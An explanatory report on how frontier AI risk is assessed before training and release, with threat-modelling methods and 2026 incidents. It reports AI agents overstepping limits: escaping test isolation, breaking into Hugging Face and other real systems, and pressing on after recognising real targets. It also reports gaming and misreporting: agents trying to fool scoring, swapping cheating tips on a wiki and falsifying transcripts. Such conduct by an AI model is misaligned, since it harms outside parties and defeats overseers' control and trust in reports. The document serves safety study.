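# Assessing the risks of frontier AI models before training and before release

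## What is assessed, and at which points in a model's life

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model about as capable as the best in existence when its developer makes it, or more so. A risk assessment is a judgement about how much harm the model could do and whether the precautions around it are good enough. Developers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI assess their own models, often with some help from outside testers. A pre-development assessment takes place before training starts, so it has to rest on forecasts. A pre-deployment assessment takes place after training, when the developer can test the model and is considering whether to let outsiders use it.

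### How a frontier model comes to exist

A frontier model is a neural network, a very large set of simple, connected processing units. Each connection has a strength, stored as a number, and these numbers are the model's weights. A training algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them when the model makes mistakes on its training examples. After training, anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model.

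Training has two main stages, pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio, from which it learns broad knowledge. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by over 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. The result is a base model, which post-training then adapts for use. One of the main post-training methods is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward can be based on people's preferences or on automatic checks, such as whether code works or a mathematical answer is right. The term "training run" covers both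 stages. Recent gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, so a test at the end of pretraining can miss much of what the finished model will be able to do.

Partway through training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints or snapshots, each of which is already a working model. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a published account of the model's abilities and safety tests, Anthropic describes taking snapshots at various points and mentions a "helpful only" version of the model with no safeguards.

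The next stage is internal use, by the developer's own staff and systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) counts internal testing as internal use, along with writing code, running experiments, and training, evaluating or monitoring other models. Release means giving people outside the developer access to the model. The developer can keep the weights and let customers use the model through a service, or publish the weights for anyone to download.

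Customers usually use a system built around a model. GPT-5 is a model, for example, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts. A system may also contain a filter that blocks harmful requests or answers. A thief who copies the weights gets the model without the filter, so the developer learns little about the consequences of a theft by assessing the whole system.

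### Hazard, capability and the kinds of risk

A car can illustrate the terms assessors use. Suppose a family plans to buy a fast car for their eighteen-year-old, who already drives the family's old one. The hazard is the thing that could do harm, here a heavy object moving quickly near people. A capability is something the car can do, such as reaching 220 kilometres an hour. Likelihood is the chance that harm occurs within some period, and severity is how bad the harm would be, from a dented bumper to several deaths. Risk combines the two. The simplest method is to multiply them for each possible outcome and add up the products, so a 1% yearly chance of a crash that injures two people counts as 0.02 injuries a year.

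Suppose the chance of a serious crash in the fast car is 2% a year. A speed limiter and extra lessons reduce it to 1.2%. This is the residual risk, the risk that remains with these safeguards in place. The teenager already had a 0.8% chance of an equally serious crash in the old car, so buying the fast car adds 0.4 percentage points, which is the marginal risk.

For an AI model, the hazard might be a terrorist group trying to make a biological weapon, and the capability might be skill at correcting mistakes in laboratory work. The safeguards include refusal training, filters, monitoring and security. A developer has to worry that somebody else who holds the weights could remove the refusal training, much as a teenager could take out a speed limiter. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists practices for AI companies to consider. One is reassessing the residual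 risk after the safeguards are in place, because those the company agreed on beforehand may prove too weak.

### Two papers and a survey from 2023

The division between assessment before training and assessment before deployment comes from *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes. The paper proposed a training risk assessment to inform the decision whether and how to train a new model, and a deployment risk assessment to review whether the model is safe to make available and what guardrails it needs.

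Both assessments would draw on tests of what a model can do and tests of whether it is inclined to do harm. As a rule of thumb, a developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that the model itself pursues the wrong goals. The developer should not count good behaviour in the model's favour without strong evidence for it.

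"Model evaluation for extreme risks" (2023) defines "extreme" as harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. For regulatory purposes, Anthropic now counts a risk as catastrophic if it involves more than 50 deaths in a single incident or a billion dollars of damage. A model could pass an assessment against the 2023 threshold and fail one against Anthropic's, so comparing two assessments requires first checking the severity each one uses.

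Two months later, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) proposed safety standards in *Frontier AI Regulation* built around two questions: which dangerous capabilities a model has or could have, and how controllable it is, meaning how reliably it does what its user or developer intends. They expected controllability to be harder to test. Shevlane and colleagues had already given one reason, that a model that could recognise a test might behave well just for the test. This was mostly a theoretical concern in 2023, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has since become more common for models to tell test settings from real use.

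Anderljung and colleagues also tied danger to marginal risk. They count a capability as dangerous only if access to the model significantly raises the risk of harm above what it would be without the model. If instructions for making a certain weapon are already easy to find, a model that repeats them adds little risk. How much a model adds depends on the baseline, since a new model may add a lot compared with a library but very little compared with last year's models.

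The same paper put assessment before deployment in its minimum set of standards and listed assessment before training among additional practices that were still "nascent". *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), a survey from that spring, shows a similar but milder ordering. It asked what companies should do if they aim to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Of the 92 experts invited, 51 answered between 26 April and 8 May 2023. Of these, 25 worked at such companies, 13 in academia and 13 at think tanks or nonprofit organisations (people could name more than one sector). None worked in government.

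Respondents rated up to 50 statements on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). Risk assessment before deployment had a mean score of 1.9, with 98% agreeing somewhat or strongly and nobody disagreeing. Assessment before training had a mean of 1.6, and Anderljung and colleagues report that 94% agreed. The statement that companies should treat internal deployments like external ones and assess them beforehand had weaker support, with a mean of 1.0.

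The respondents were a small group that overlapped with the people making the proposals. Seven of the 33 who allowed the survey to print their names had also co-written *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. Schuett and colleagues used their own judgment of who counted as an expert to choose whom to invite, and they suspected that abstract wording had increased agreement. A respondent could endorse assessment before training without committing to how thorough it should be or when companies should begin. The survey is good evidence that few specialists objected to the idea in 2023. The companies were already doing extensive assessments before deployment, but Schuett and colleagues could find no public information about any assessment before training.

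### Four decision points

Two assessments are too few. Shevlane and colleagues wanted tests at regular intervals during training, and they noted that internal deployments could need a separate evaluation, particularly when the model helps AI researchers write code. A developer can therefore stop and decide whether to proceed at four points: before training, at checkpoints, before internal use and before release. At each successive point, the developer has better evidence but less ability to undo its decision.

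As an example, a hypothetical developer, whose figures here are all illustrative, plans a model with a trillion weights, which at two bytes each will fill a 2-terabyte file. Training will take four months, followed by two months of testing and internal use, with release at the end of the sixth month. Real intervals between first internal use and release vary a good deal. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives an interval of roughly six months for GPT-4 and at least six weeks for Claude Mythos Preview, counting to the latter's public announcement.

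The planned run uses four times the effective compute of the run that produced the developer's previous model. Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training, and effective compute adjusts it for better methods:

effective compute = amount of calculation × efficiency of the methods

If the new run does twice as many calculations as the old one, and better algorithms get twice as much out of each calculation, effective compute rises by a factor of 2 × 2 = 4. Anderljung and colleagues similarly suggested defining a "large jump" as a multiple of the compute used for the most compute-intensive model known to be safe. The invented developer's jump is fourfold by that measure if its previous model is that baseline.

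Before training, the developer has no new model to test, but it can study its earlier models and the small experimental ones that lead up to the new run, and try to project the results forward. The UK government also lists expert forecasts, recent research and audits of the training data as useful evidence. Projections from small models can miss abilities that appear only at larger scale. However, the developer can still delay the run, change the data or the training method, or train a smaller model, and no weights exist for anyone to steal. Abandoning the plan can waste reserved computing time and break promises to customers. Shevlane and colleagues therefore advised developers to keep other useful work ready for idle chips and to avoid firm promises about launch dates for particular models.

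Two months into training, the invented developer has a checkpoint and can replace some of its forecasts with measurements. These are provisional because half of the run remains, but they can reveal things that later tests miss. Shevlane and colleagues warned that results from the end of a long development process will probably reveal little about the base model, especially after safety training. If the checkpoint's results are worrying, the developer can pause, return to an earlier checkpoint and change its methods, or delete the weights. None of these options recovers the two months of computing. Deletion works only if nobody else has a copy, and a model can be stolen or leaked, and do harm, long before anyone decides to release it.

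The third decision comes at the start of the fifth month, when staff want to begin using the model. By then it is more or less complete, but the developer knows it only from tests, and there is pressure to keep the tests short. In the case of Claude Mythos Preview, early signs during training suggested a very capable model, and Anthropic, for the first time, held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before opening an early version to widespread internal use on 24 February 2026. The review was meant to check that the model would not damage the company's own infrastructure. The model passed, but according to *Section 4a*, an unofficial set of notes on the system card, the review missed the most concerning behaviours, which came to light only in monitored use afterwards.

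A developer can cut off its own staff's access to a model within hours, but the work the model has already done is harder to withdraw. Delaney and colleagues point out that a model in internal use may help produce the training data, tests and code for its successors, and that sabotage there could compound over time and be hard to detect.

At the end of the sixth month, the invented developer makes its release decision with more evidence than it has had at any earlier point: full test results, reports from outside testers, trials of the safeguards and two months of experience from its own staff. Even so, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of an "evaluation gap": performance in tests before deployment does not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world. Outside users far outnumber testers and will try things that no tester thought of.

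How much a developer can undo after release depends on how it releases the model. If it offers the model through a service, it can tighten the filters, cut off a customer, return to an older version or withdraw the model entirely, but it cannot undo harm that has already happened. If it publishes the weights, it cannot recall them. There are options in between, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats the decision as including how and under what conditions to release a model, as well as whether to release it. Anthropic, for example, gave Mythos Preview to a small number of partners for defensive security work and did not make it generally available.

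Assessment continues after release. Anderljung and colleagues suggested repeating a light version of it about every three months, because users find new ways to get more out of a model, and again before any large update. Shevlane and colleagues wrote that if an update is big enough, the new version could go through the whole process again.

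## How a model can cause harm before anyone decides to release it

In early 2025, the safety policies of companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind centred on testing a model shortly before its public release. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, an essay METR published that January, explains why such tests come too late for some of the most serious risks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, included its own past work in the criticism.

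### METR's argument

METR starts from the premise that a developer can endanger outsiders just by possessing a powerful AI model or using it internally. By contrast, a car or toy mainly endangers the people who buy it, so its maker can test for crash safety or choking hazards just before sale. METR compared powerful AI models to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, whose developers have to take strong security measures long before anyone uses them.

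The next premise is that the danger starts during training. A thief could take a checkpoint instead of waiting for the final version, and METR pointed out that a model could pursue an unintended goal during training. A test just before release does little to prevent theft, because a thief may already have the weights or may take them later whatever the test shows. If staff have been using the model for two months before the test, one of them could already have misused it, or the model itself could already have done damage.

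METR therefore wanted developers to forecast a model's abilities before training it, to test it for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use, and to secure their model weights before developing more powerful models. It also asked for more openness, because the public cannot prepare for a model or object to it without knowing it exists. METR still thought tests before release were probably necessary, because they can prevent outsiders from using a developer's service for cybercrime or for help with weapons of mass destruction.

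The argument matters more for more powerful models, because leaking a model with little marginal risk does little harm. METR was writing about models that could automate AI research or help to build advanced biological weapons, and it gave no example of a model that had harmed outsiders before release. A sceptic in January 2025 could have accepted every step of the argument and still thought the danger was some years away.

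METR notes in a footnote that taking a model off a public service stops outsiders from misusing it there, and that ending internal use stops the risks of internal use. Ending a training run, however, does not remove the risk of theft, because the weights still exist. Suppose the invented developer finishes training at the end of the fourth month, dislikes the test results and cancels the release at the end of the sixth. If it keeps the 2-terabyte file for another three years in case it proves useful, somebody could steal the model at any point in the 38 months after training ended.

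### Four routes to harm

METR described three routes by which an unreleased model could harm outsiders, and the events of 2026 exposed a fourth.

Outsiders could steal the model's weights, or an employee could leak them. Employees could also misuse the model for their own ends, whether ideological or practical. METR doubted that society would want a few people to decide in secret how to use a very powerful system.

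The model could also take harmful actions itself, during training or internal use. METR had in mind a model that sabotages AI research, copies its own weights to computers outside the company's control, or wins human supporters by persuasion or coercion. The tests themselves can also cause harm, though METR did not list this route. To find out the most a model can do, testers switch off some of its safeguards and give it a dangerous task, such as breaking into a computer. If the test environment is not fully isolated, the model may attack a real target.

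The last two routes can overlap, since a model may behave badly during a test. To separate them, an assessor has to ask whether the model went beyond its instructions or a faulty test pointed it at real targets. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave different answers about their own cases.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. In each of the 898 tasks in the test, ExploitGym, a model must exploit a weakness in software. OpenAI ran the models as agents, copies that use software tools to work through a task on their own. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from helping with cyberattacks.

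On 8 July agents got past this isolation, reached the public internet and began leaving messages for one another. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. According to OpenAI's August technical report, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained access to a limited amount of internal data. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

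Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's alarm came on 19 July, eleven days after the activity began, and concerned agents that were by then breaking into OpenAI's own research computers. OpenAI didn't connect the two incidents and realise that its models had attacked Hugging Face until 20 July.

Most of the agents were running a model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes it as an internal research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model that played a smaller part. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, put the two models' shares at roughly 95% and 5%. This is the incident's strongest support for METR's argument, because a company that assesses only the models it plans to release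 would never have assessed the one that did most of the damage.

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. They estimated that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many of these agents had tasks that may have been impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. Unable to succeed honestly, the agents looked for ways to cheat. In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that they had been after the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. Either goal was narrow, and nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was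 probably unauthorised and went ahead anyway, while others refused to take part.

The investigators' figures are good enough to show the scale of the attack, but the inquiry had limits. OpenAI set its scope, which covered 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from the report. The three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and could not query the internal model. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to work through about 1,300 very long transcripts, and they caught it making errors. They also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as small experiments.

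OpenAI had warnings well before the agents got out on 8 July. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the improvised message board and noticed some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the same test, but on-call staff advised that it didn't need to be stopped. On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and responders found that someone or something had taken control of it. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

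The aftermath is also relevant to METR's point about reversibility, because a developer that wants to withdraw an unreleased model has to know where all the copies are. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with this family of models and locked away the weights by 23 July, but on 29 July it found another checkpoint from the family still in use.

### Harm during training runs

The July incident happened during a test, but OpenAI says that during training runs in May, agents had already found and used login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. They used them once to search for a file and once to set up a small program on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that the second episode was connected to the July attack. The damage seems to have been slight, but the episodes support METR's claim that the danger begins in training.

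Press reports also described a swarm of OpenAI agents that took over DseWiki in May. DseWiki is a nearly dormant German wiki about programming that anyone can edit. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, counted more than 15,000 edits by AI agents over about two months. The agents used the pages to swap answers and tips for cheating on tasks OpenAI had set them.

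The activity began in May, though most of it came later. According to a timeline by the software developer Simon Willison, agents made test edits on a different wiki on 11 May and began posting to DseWiki on 24 May. About 13,000 of the edits were made in the week from 16 June. By then, a human moderator had started deleting the pages, and agents responded by making backup copies.

There is strong evidence linking the accounts to OpenAI. About half had names that referred to the company, and on 5 September OpenAI acknowledged what it called the "wiki incident", according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). It did so only after Reuters had broken the story, and Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. It is less clear how serious the episode was. The National CIO Review's *OpenAI Agents Break Out of Testing and Hijack German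 Wiki* cites an outside expert who considered some of the agents' activity attempted hacking, but OpenAI disputed that description.

Better isolation of sealed environments would not have stopped the wiki agents, because OpenAI had allowed them onto the web (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). The claims about further websites are weaker evidence. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) cautioned that most of the finds consist of a handful of posts, that nobody has independently confirmed many of them, and that volunteers have not traced most of the new sites to any company.

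On 18 June an OpenAI research model entered a restricted statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found the intrusion in mid-August while reviewing old training and evaluation runs, and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. In October OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, two of which it rated "critical". Those two had also taken months to come to light, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

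### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. It reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests in which a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, spread over six runs, in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The earliest was in April, about three months before the review. Anthropic had reached two of the three victims when it published its account on 30 July, and neither had noticed anything.

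Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, if the invented developer made 50,000 test runs (an illustrative figure), it should expect about two to end in a real break-in. The rate is only a rough guide, because four of the six runs hit the same organisation and all six depended on the same kind of mistake. Spot checks are a poor defence against events this rare, because somebody who read a random thousand of Anthropic's transcripts would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six.

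The mistake was that the test environment was connected to the internet. Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that ran the environment, had misunderstood each other, and both thought it was sealed. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, and had asked them to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information.

The models differed in how they responded to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 got into a company's database and extracted credentials. In all four of its runs, it eventually identified the company as real in its written reasoning, but it never stopped for that reason. Claude Mythos 5 released harmful software that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. Early in the run, it had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, but it then convinced itself that it was in a simulation.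 An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application, concluded that the target was real and stopped.

Other organisations' tests caused trouble too. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models had also reached the internet from Irregular's environment and broken into a real website. The UK government's AI Security Institute had deliberately given agents internet access to imitate a real attacker's conditions, and it identified 19 events in which they went beyond the limits of the test. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another company's models. The institute's monitoring detected the activity on 28 July, three days after the test began, and staff contained it within about an hour.

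### What the companies' replies leave standing

Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning that people had set up the tests badly and the models had not been pursuing goals of their own. Several facts support this view. The models had been told to attack something, had false information about where they were, and used only basic techniques. Anthropic found no sign that any of them had tried to escape the test.

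The faulty setup explains some of the runs better than others. It explains why Opus 4.7 attacked a real company, but not why the model continued after recognising that the company was real. Anthropic said that the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behaviour. It was somewhat reassured that the newest model was the one that stopped, but warned that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. METR was in talks with Anthropic about an independent review.

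The distinction matters for deciding what to fix, because a developer can correct an operational failure by checking its test environments more carefully, whereas an alignment failure calls for changes in how it trains the model. OpenAI's case is harder to blame on the test setup alone, because OpenAI had intended and tested the isolation that its agents got around, and it describes their behaviour as misaligned. The distinction makes little difference to METR's argument, because third parties lost control of their data in both companies' incidents, and an assessment just before release would not have prevented either one.

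Both companies also said that the safeguards on their released products would have caught the behaviour. Anthropic gave no test results to support this. OpenAI reported that when it repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold. It also found that its monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

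These results suggest that customers using the released products were much safer from this kind of behaviour than Hugging Face was, but they are less reassuring about the time before release. OpenAI tested its monitors on an attack it already knew about, after improving them with hindsight, and they may do worse on a new one. Someone also has to act on an alert, and on 27 June nobody did. The safeguards were missing because testers switch them off to measure what the underlying model can do. Anthropic acknowledged that such tests are safe only if the environment keeps the model contained. If a model is best protected after release, this sort of accident is most likely in the months before it.

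Following METR's advice to test earlier and more often means running unfamiliar models with their safeguards off more often, so a developer that does this also needs safer test environments. The incidents may also have legal consequences. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported that EU investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open as early as December 2026.

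### Which routes have documented cases

Harm from tests is the best documented of the four routes. Both companies have admitted to it, with dates and numbers, and so have two outside testing organisations. Models also took harmful actions during training when agents used Hugging Face accounts in May, and probably in the German wiki incident, though the known damage was small. None of these incidents involved a model harming outsiders while staff used it for everyday work, so that part of METR's argument is still based on reasoning.

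These incidents are better evidence of when models can cause harm than of how severe the harm could be. METR was worried about large risks to the public, whereas the known damage consists mostly of breached systems, stolen data and misused accounts. The incidents do show that models can now carry out a real attack for days without human direction, which was still a forecast in January 2025.

The concern about misuse by insiders also rests on reasoning, because none of the incidents began with an employee who set out to do harm. The lack of cases is weak evidence that such misuse does not happen. OpenAI took about two months to notice that a model had entered a government portal, and an employee who wanted to hide their actions could be harder to catch.

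METR argued that theft is a risk because criminals and hostile governments would want powerful weights, and because weights can be stolen for as long as they exist. No model was stolen in the incidents of 2026, but agents did gain full administrator access to a cluster of OpenAI's research computers, and OpenAI expects human attackers to use teams of agents in the same way. The likelihood of theft depends on who wants the weights and how well the developer guards them.

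## Describing how harm could happen and setting limits in advance

A threat model is a step-by-step account of who or what could cause a given harm and how the AI model would contribute. Broad categories such as theft or misuse are a starting point, but they are too vague to test or quantify. An assessor needs a narrower question, such as whether a small group with some training in biology could use the model to make and release a dangerous pathogen.

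### Building a threat model

The assessor first chooses an actor and a harm. Researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, set out one way to do this in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), describing each scenario by its actor, target and type of attack. For cyberattacks, their lists of each allowed 560 combinations. They dropped the implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence targets, and favoured types of attack that have been common in the past. They admit that this makes the method likely to miss new types of attack, such as one an AI agent carries out by itself.

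A label like "terrorist" gives too little information about the actor. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project, proposes six attributes: technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Zhang wants developers to write these down before they test a model, much as medical researchers register their analysis plan before a trial. Otherwise a developer that gets a worrying result can decide afterwards that real attackers would be less skilled than its testers.

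The assessor then lists the steps between the actor and the harm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares these steps to the rungs of a ladder. The actor already has the skills or resources for some rungs, AI can add others, and the rest are still missing. A model that adds several rungs may add little risk if the actor still lacks an essential one.

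It is hard to know how finely to divide the steps. Narrow steps are easier to estimate and to match with a test of the model. But a detailed list takes more of the experts' time and can leave out routes that an expert would have allowed for in a broader judgement.

### Four kinds of threat

For biological weapons, the actor could be a lone attacker, a terrorist group or a state. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) identifies three barriers that stop lone attackers from starting an epidemic: knowing which pathogen could cause one, having the laboratory skill to make it, and planning an attack that gets past the authorities. Chemical attackers face similar barriers, but chemicals do not spread from person to person, so the harm depends more on how much the attackers can make and release.

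Cyberattacks are far more common, so the assessor has more past cases to learn from. The SaferAI researchers measure the harm in dollars and take the steps of an attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard list of what attackers do, such as getting into a network, moving through it and copying data. A model may make each step more likely to succeed and may also let one attacker run many more attacks.

In a loss-of-control scenario, the AI model is itself the actor. It might pursue a goal nobody intended, get past the limits on its access, escape notice and do harm before people can stop it. The break-in at Hugging Face followed roughly this course on a small scale. Murray and colleagues point out that all the risk in this scenario is marginal risk, because without the model there is no actor and therefore no baseline. They expect their method to work for loss of control, but have tested it in depth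 only on cyberattacks.

Automated AI research, in which models do much of the work of building better models, could make the other dangers worse, including loss of control, rather than lead to one particular harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a limit based on the pace of progress. The assessor chooses a measure of AI progress, works out its usual trend and checks whether a new model breaks that trend. However, this method can detect a speed-up only after it has begun.

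### A worked case

Suppose the invented developer is worried about small groups that want to carry out a chemical or biological attack. All the figures here are illustrative. A group has a 50% chance of making a workable plan, a 20% chance of then getting the materials, a 10% chance of then producing a working weapon, and a 50% chance of then using it before anyone intervenes. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, so the chance of the whole attack succeeding is their product:

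0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 0.5%

Without safeguards, the planned model would raise the chance of producing a working weapon from 10% to 30%, which would triple the overall success rate to 1.5%. If the model instead made planning certain to succeed, the overall rate would only double.

Ten groups a year attempt an attack, and a successful attack kills 200 people. The expected number of deaths a year is the number of attempts times the success rate times the deaths per success:

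without the model: 10 × 0.005 × 200 = 10

with the model: 10 × 0.015 × 200 = 30

The model therefore adds 0.1 successful attacks and 20 expected deaths a year. "Expected" here means averaged over many years. Most years would have no additional deaths, but about once a decade an additional attack would kill 200 people.

Each of these inputs is a guess, and the answer moves when any of them changes:

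| Change to the guesses | Expected deaths the model adds each year |
|---|---|
| No change | 20 |
| 5 groups try, not 10 | 10 |
| 20 groups try, not 10 | 40 |
| Success rate with the model is 1%, not 1.5% | 10 |
| Success rate with the model is 3%, not 1.5% | 50 |
| Success rate without the model is 1%, not 0.5% | 10 |
| A success kills 50 people, not 200 | 5 |
| A success kills 1,000 people, not 200 | 100 |
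| The model also encourages 5 more groups to try | 35 |

An assessor can easily overlook the last change. Five more groups without the model's help would add 5 expected deaths, and the higher success rate alone would add 20. Together they would add 35, because the new groups would also have the higher success rate.

Errors in the estimates also multiply. Suppose each group's attempt has a 0.5% chance of success without the model. If 5 groups try each year, the model raises the success rate to 1%, and each success kills 50 people, the model adds 1.25 expected deaths a year. With 20 groups, a 3% success rate and 1,000 deaths per success, it adds 500, which is 400 times as many.

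### Getting numbers from experts

Nobody has a reliable count of how many groups would attempt such an attack, so the developer has to ask experts. In structured elicitation, experts follow a fixed procedure to answer the same precisely worded questions. The best-known procedure is the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again. SaferAI used a version called IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), in which the experts also hold a discussion between the two rounds and the researchers combine only the second set of answers.

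For each quantity, SaferAI asked the experts for a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the two extremes. For example, an expert might estimate that between 3 and 30 groups would attempt an attack, with a best guess of 10 and 80% confidence in that range.

A computer then picks a random value for each quantity, favouring values the expert thought likely, and calculates the result. One draw might be 7 groups, a rise of 0.8 percentage points in the success rate and 300 deaths per success, which gives about 17 added deaths a year. The computer repeats this many thousands of times, a method called Monte Carlo simulation, so the developer can see how widely the results vary. SaferAI's ranges reflect uncertainty about averages, so Murray and colleagues warn that they probably understate the risk where rare, enormous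 disasters account for much of the harm.

Experts can also be overconfident. A calibration check compares their confidence with how often they are right. For example, someone who is 90% sure of each of 20 answers should get about 18 right. SaferAI gave its experts simple exercises of this kind. It also tested one reviewer by secretly altering 3 of the 12 probabilities he was about to check, and he objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but the test involved only one person in one field.

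Comparing forecasts with later results is more informative. Parry, Williams and colleagues did this in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, for a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks related to making viruses. Some had only the internet, and the others also had AI models from mid-2025. Before the results came in, 77 forecasters predicted what share of the novices would complete the three core tasks. Their median forecast for the group with AI was 27%, but 5.2% of that group completed them. In the internet-only group 6.6% did, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

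The forecasters included 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. Their median guess for the AI group was 16%, compared with 40% among the 17 virologists. Both samples are small, so the gap may be partly chance, but it is a reason to include skilled forecasters on a panel as well as specialists.

An earlier survey of 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), shows the opposite mistake. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most respondents thought that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Forecasters have thus overestimated how much practical help models gave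 novices and underestimated how quickly models improved on tests. A developer planning its next model should allow for both kinds of error.

### Published models of cyber and biological misuse

SaferAI applied its method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) multiplied the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. To link these quantities to a model's abilities, they asked how each quantity would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty in Cybench and BountyBench, two tests of hacking skill.

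The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The nine covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, which required about 50 estimates from each expert. For the other eight scenarios, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts with different backgrounds.

The best AI of October 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest proportional rise in amateur phishing. The expected damage grew further when the researchers assumed a model that could reliably do every task in both tests. It fell in the other two scenarios, which the researchers attribute partly to the simulated experts giving narrower ranges than the baseline had used. For ransomware, where the researchers had estimates from both human and simulated experts, the human experts predicted much larger increases in risk, sometimes more than ten times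 as large.

The results for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low. They are also out of date. The best models solved about 55% of Cybench at the time, compared with about 93% in 2026, according to Anterola and colleagues. The SaferAI team advised against using its exact numbers to make decisions.

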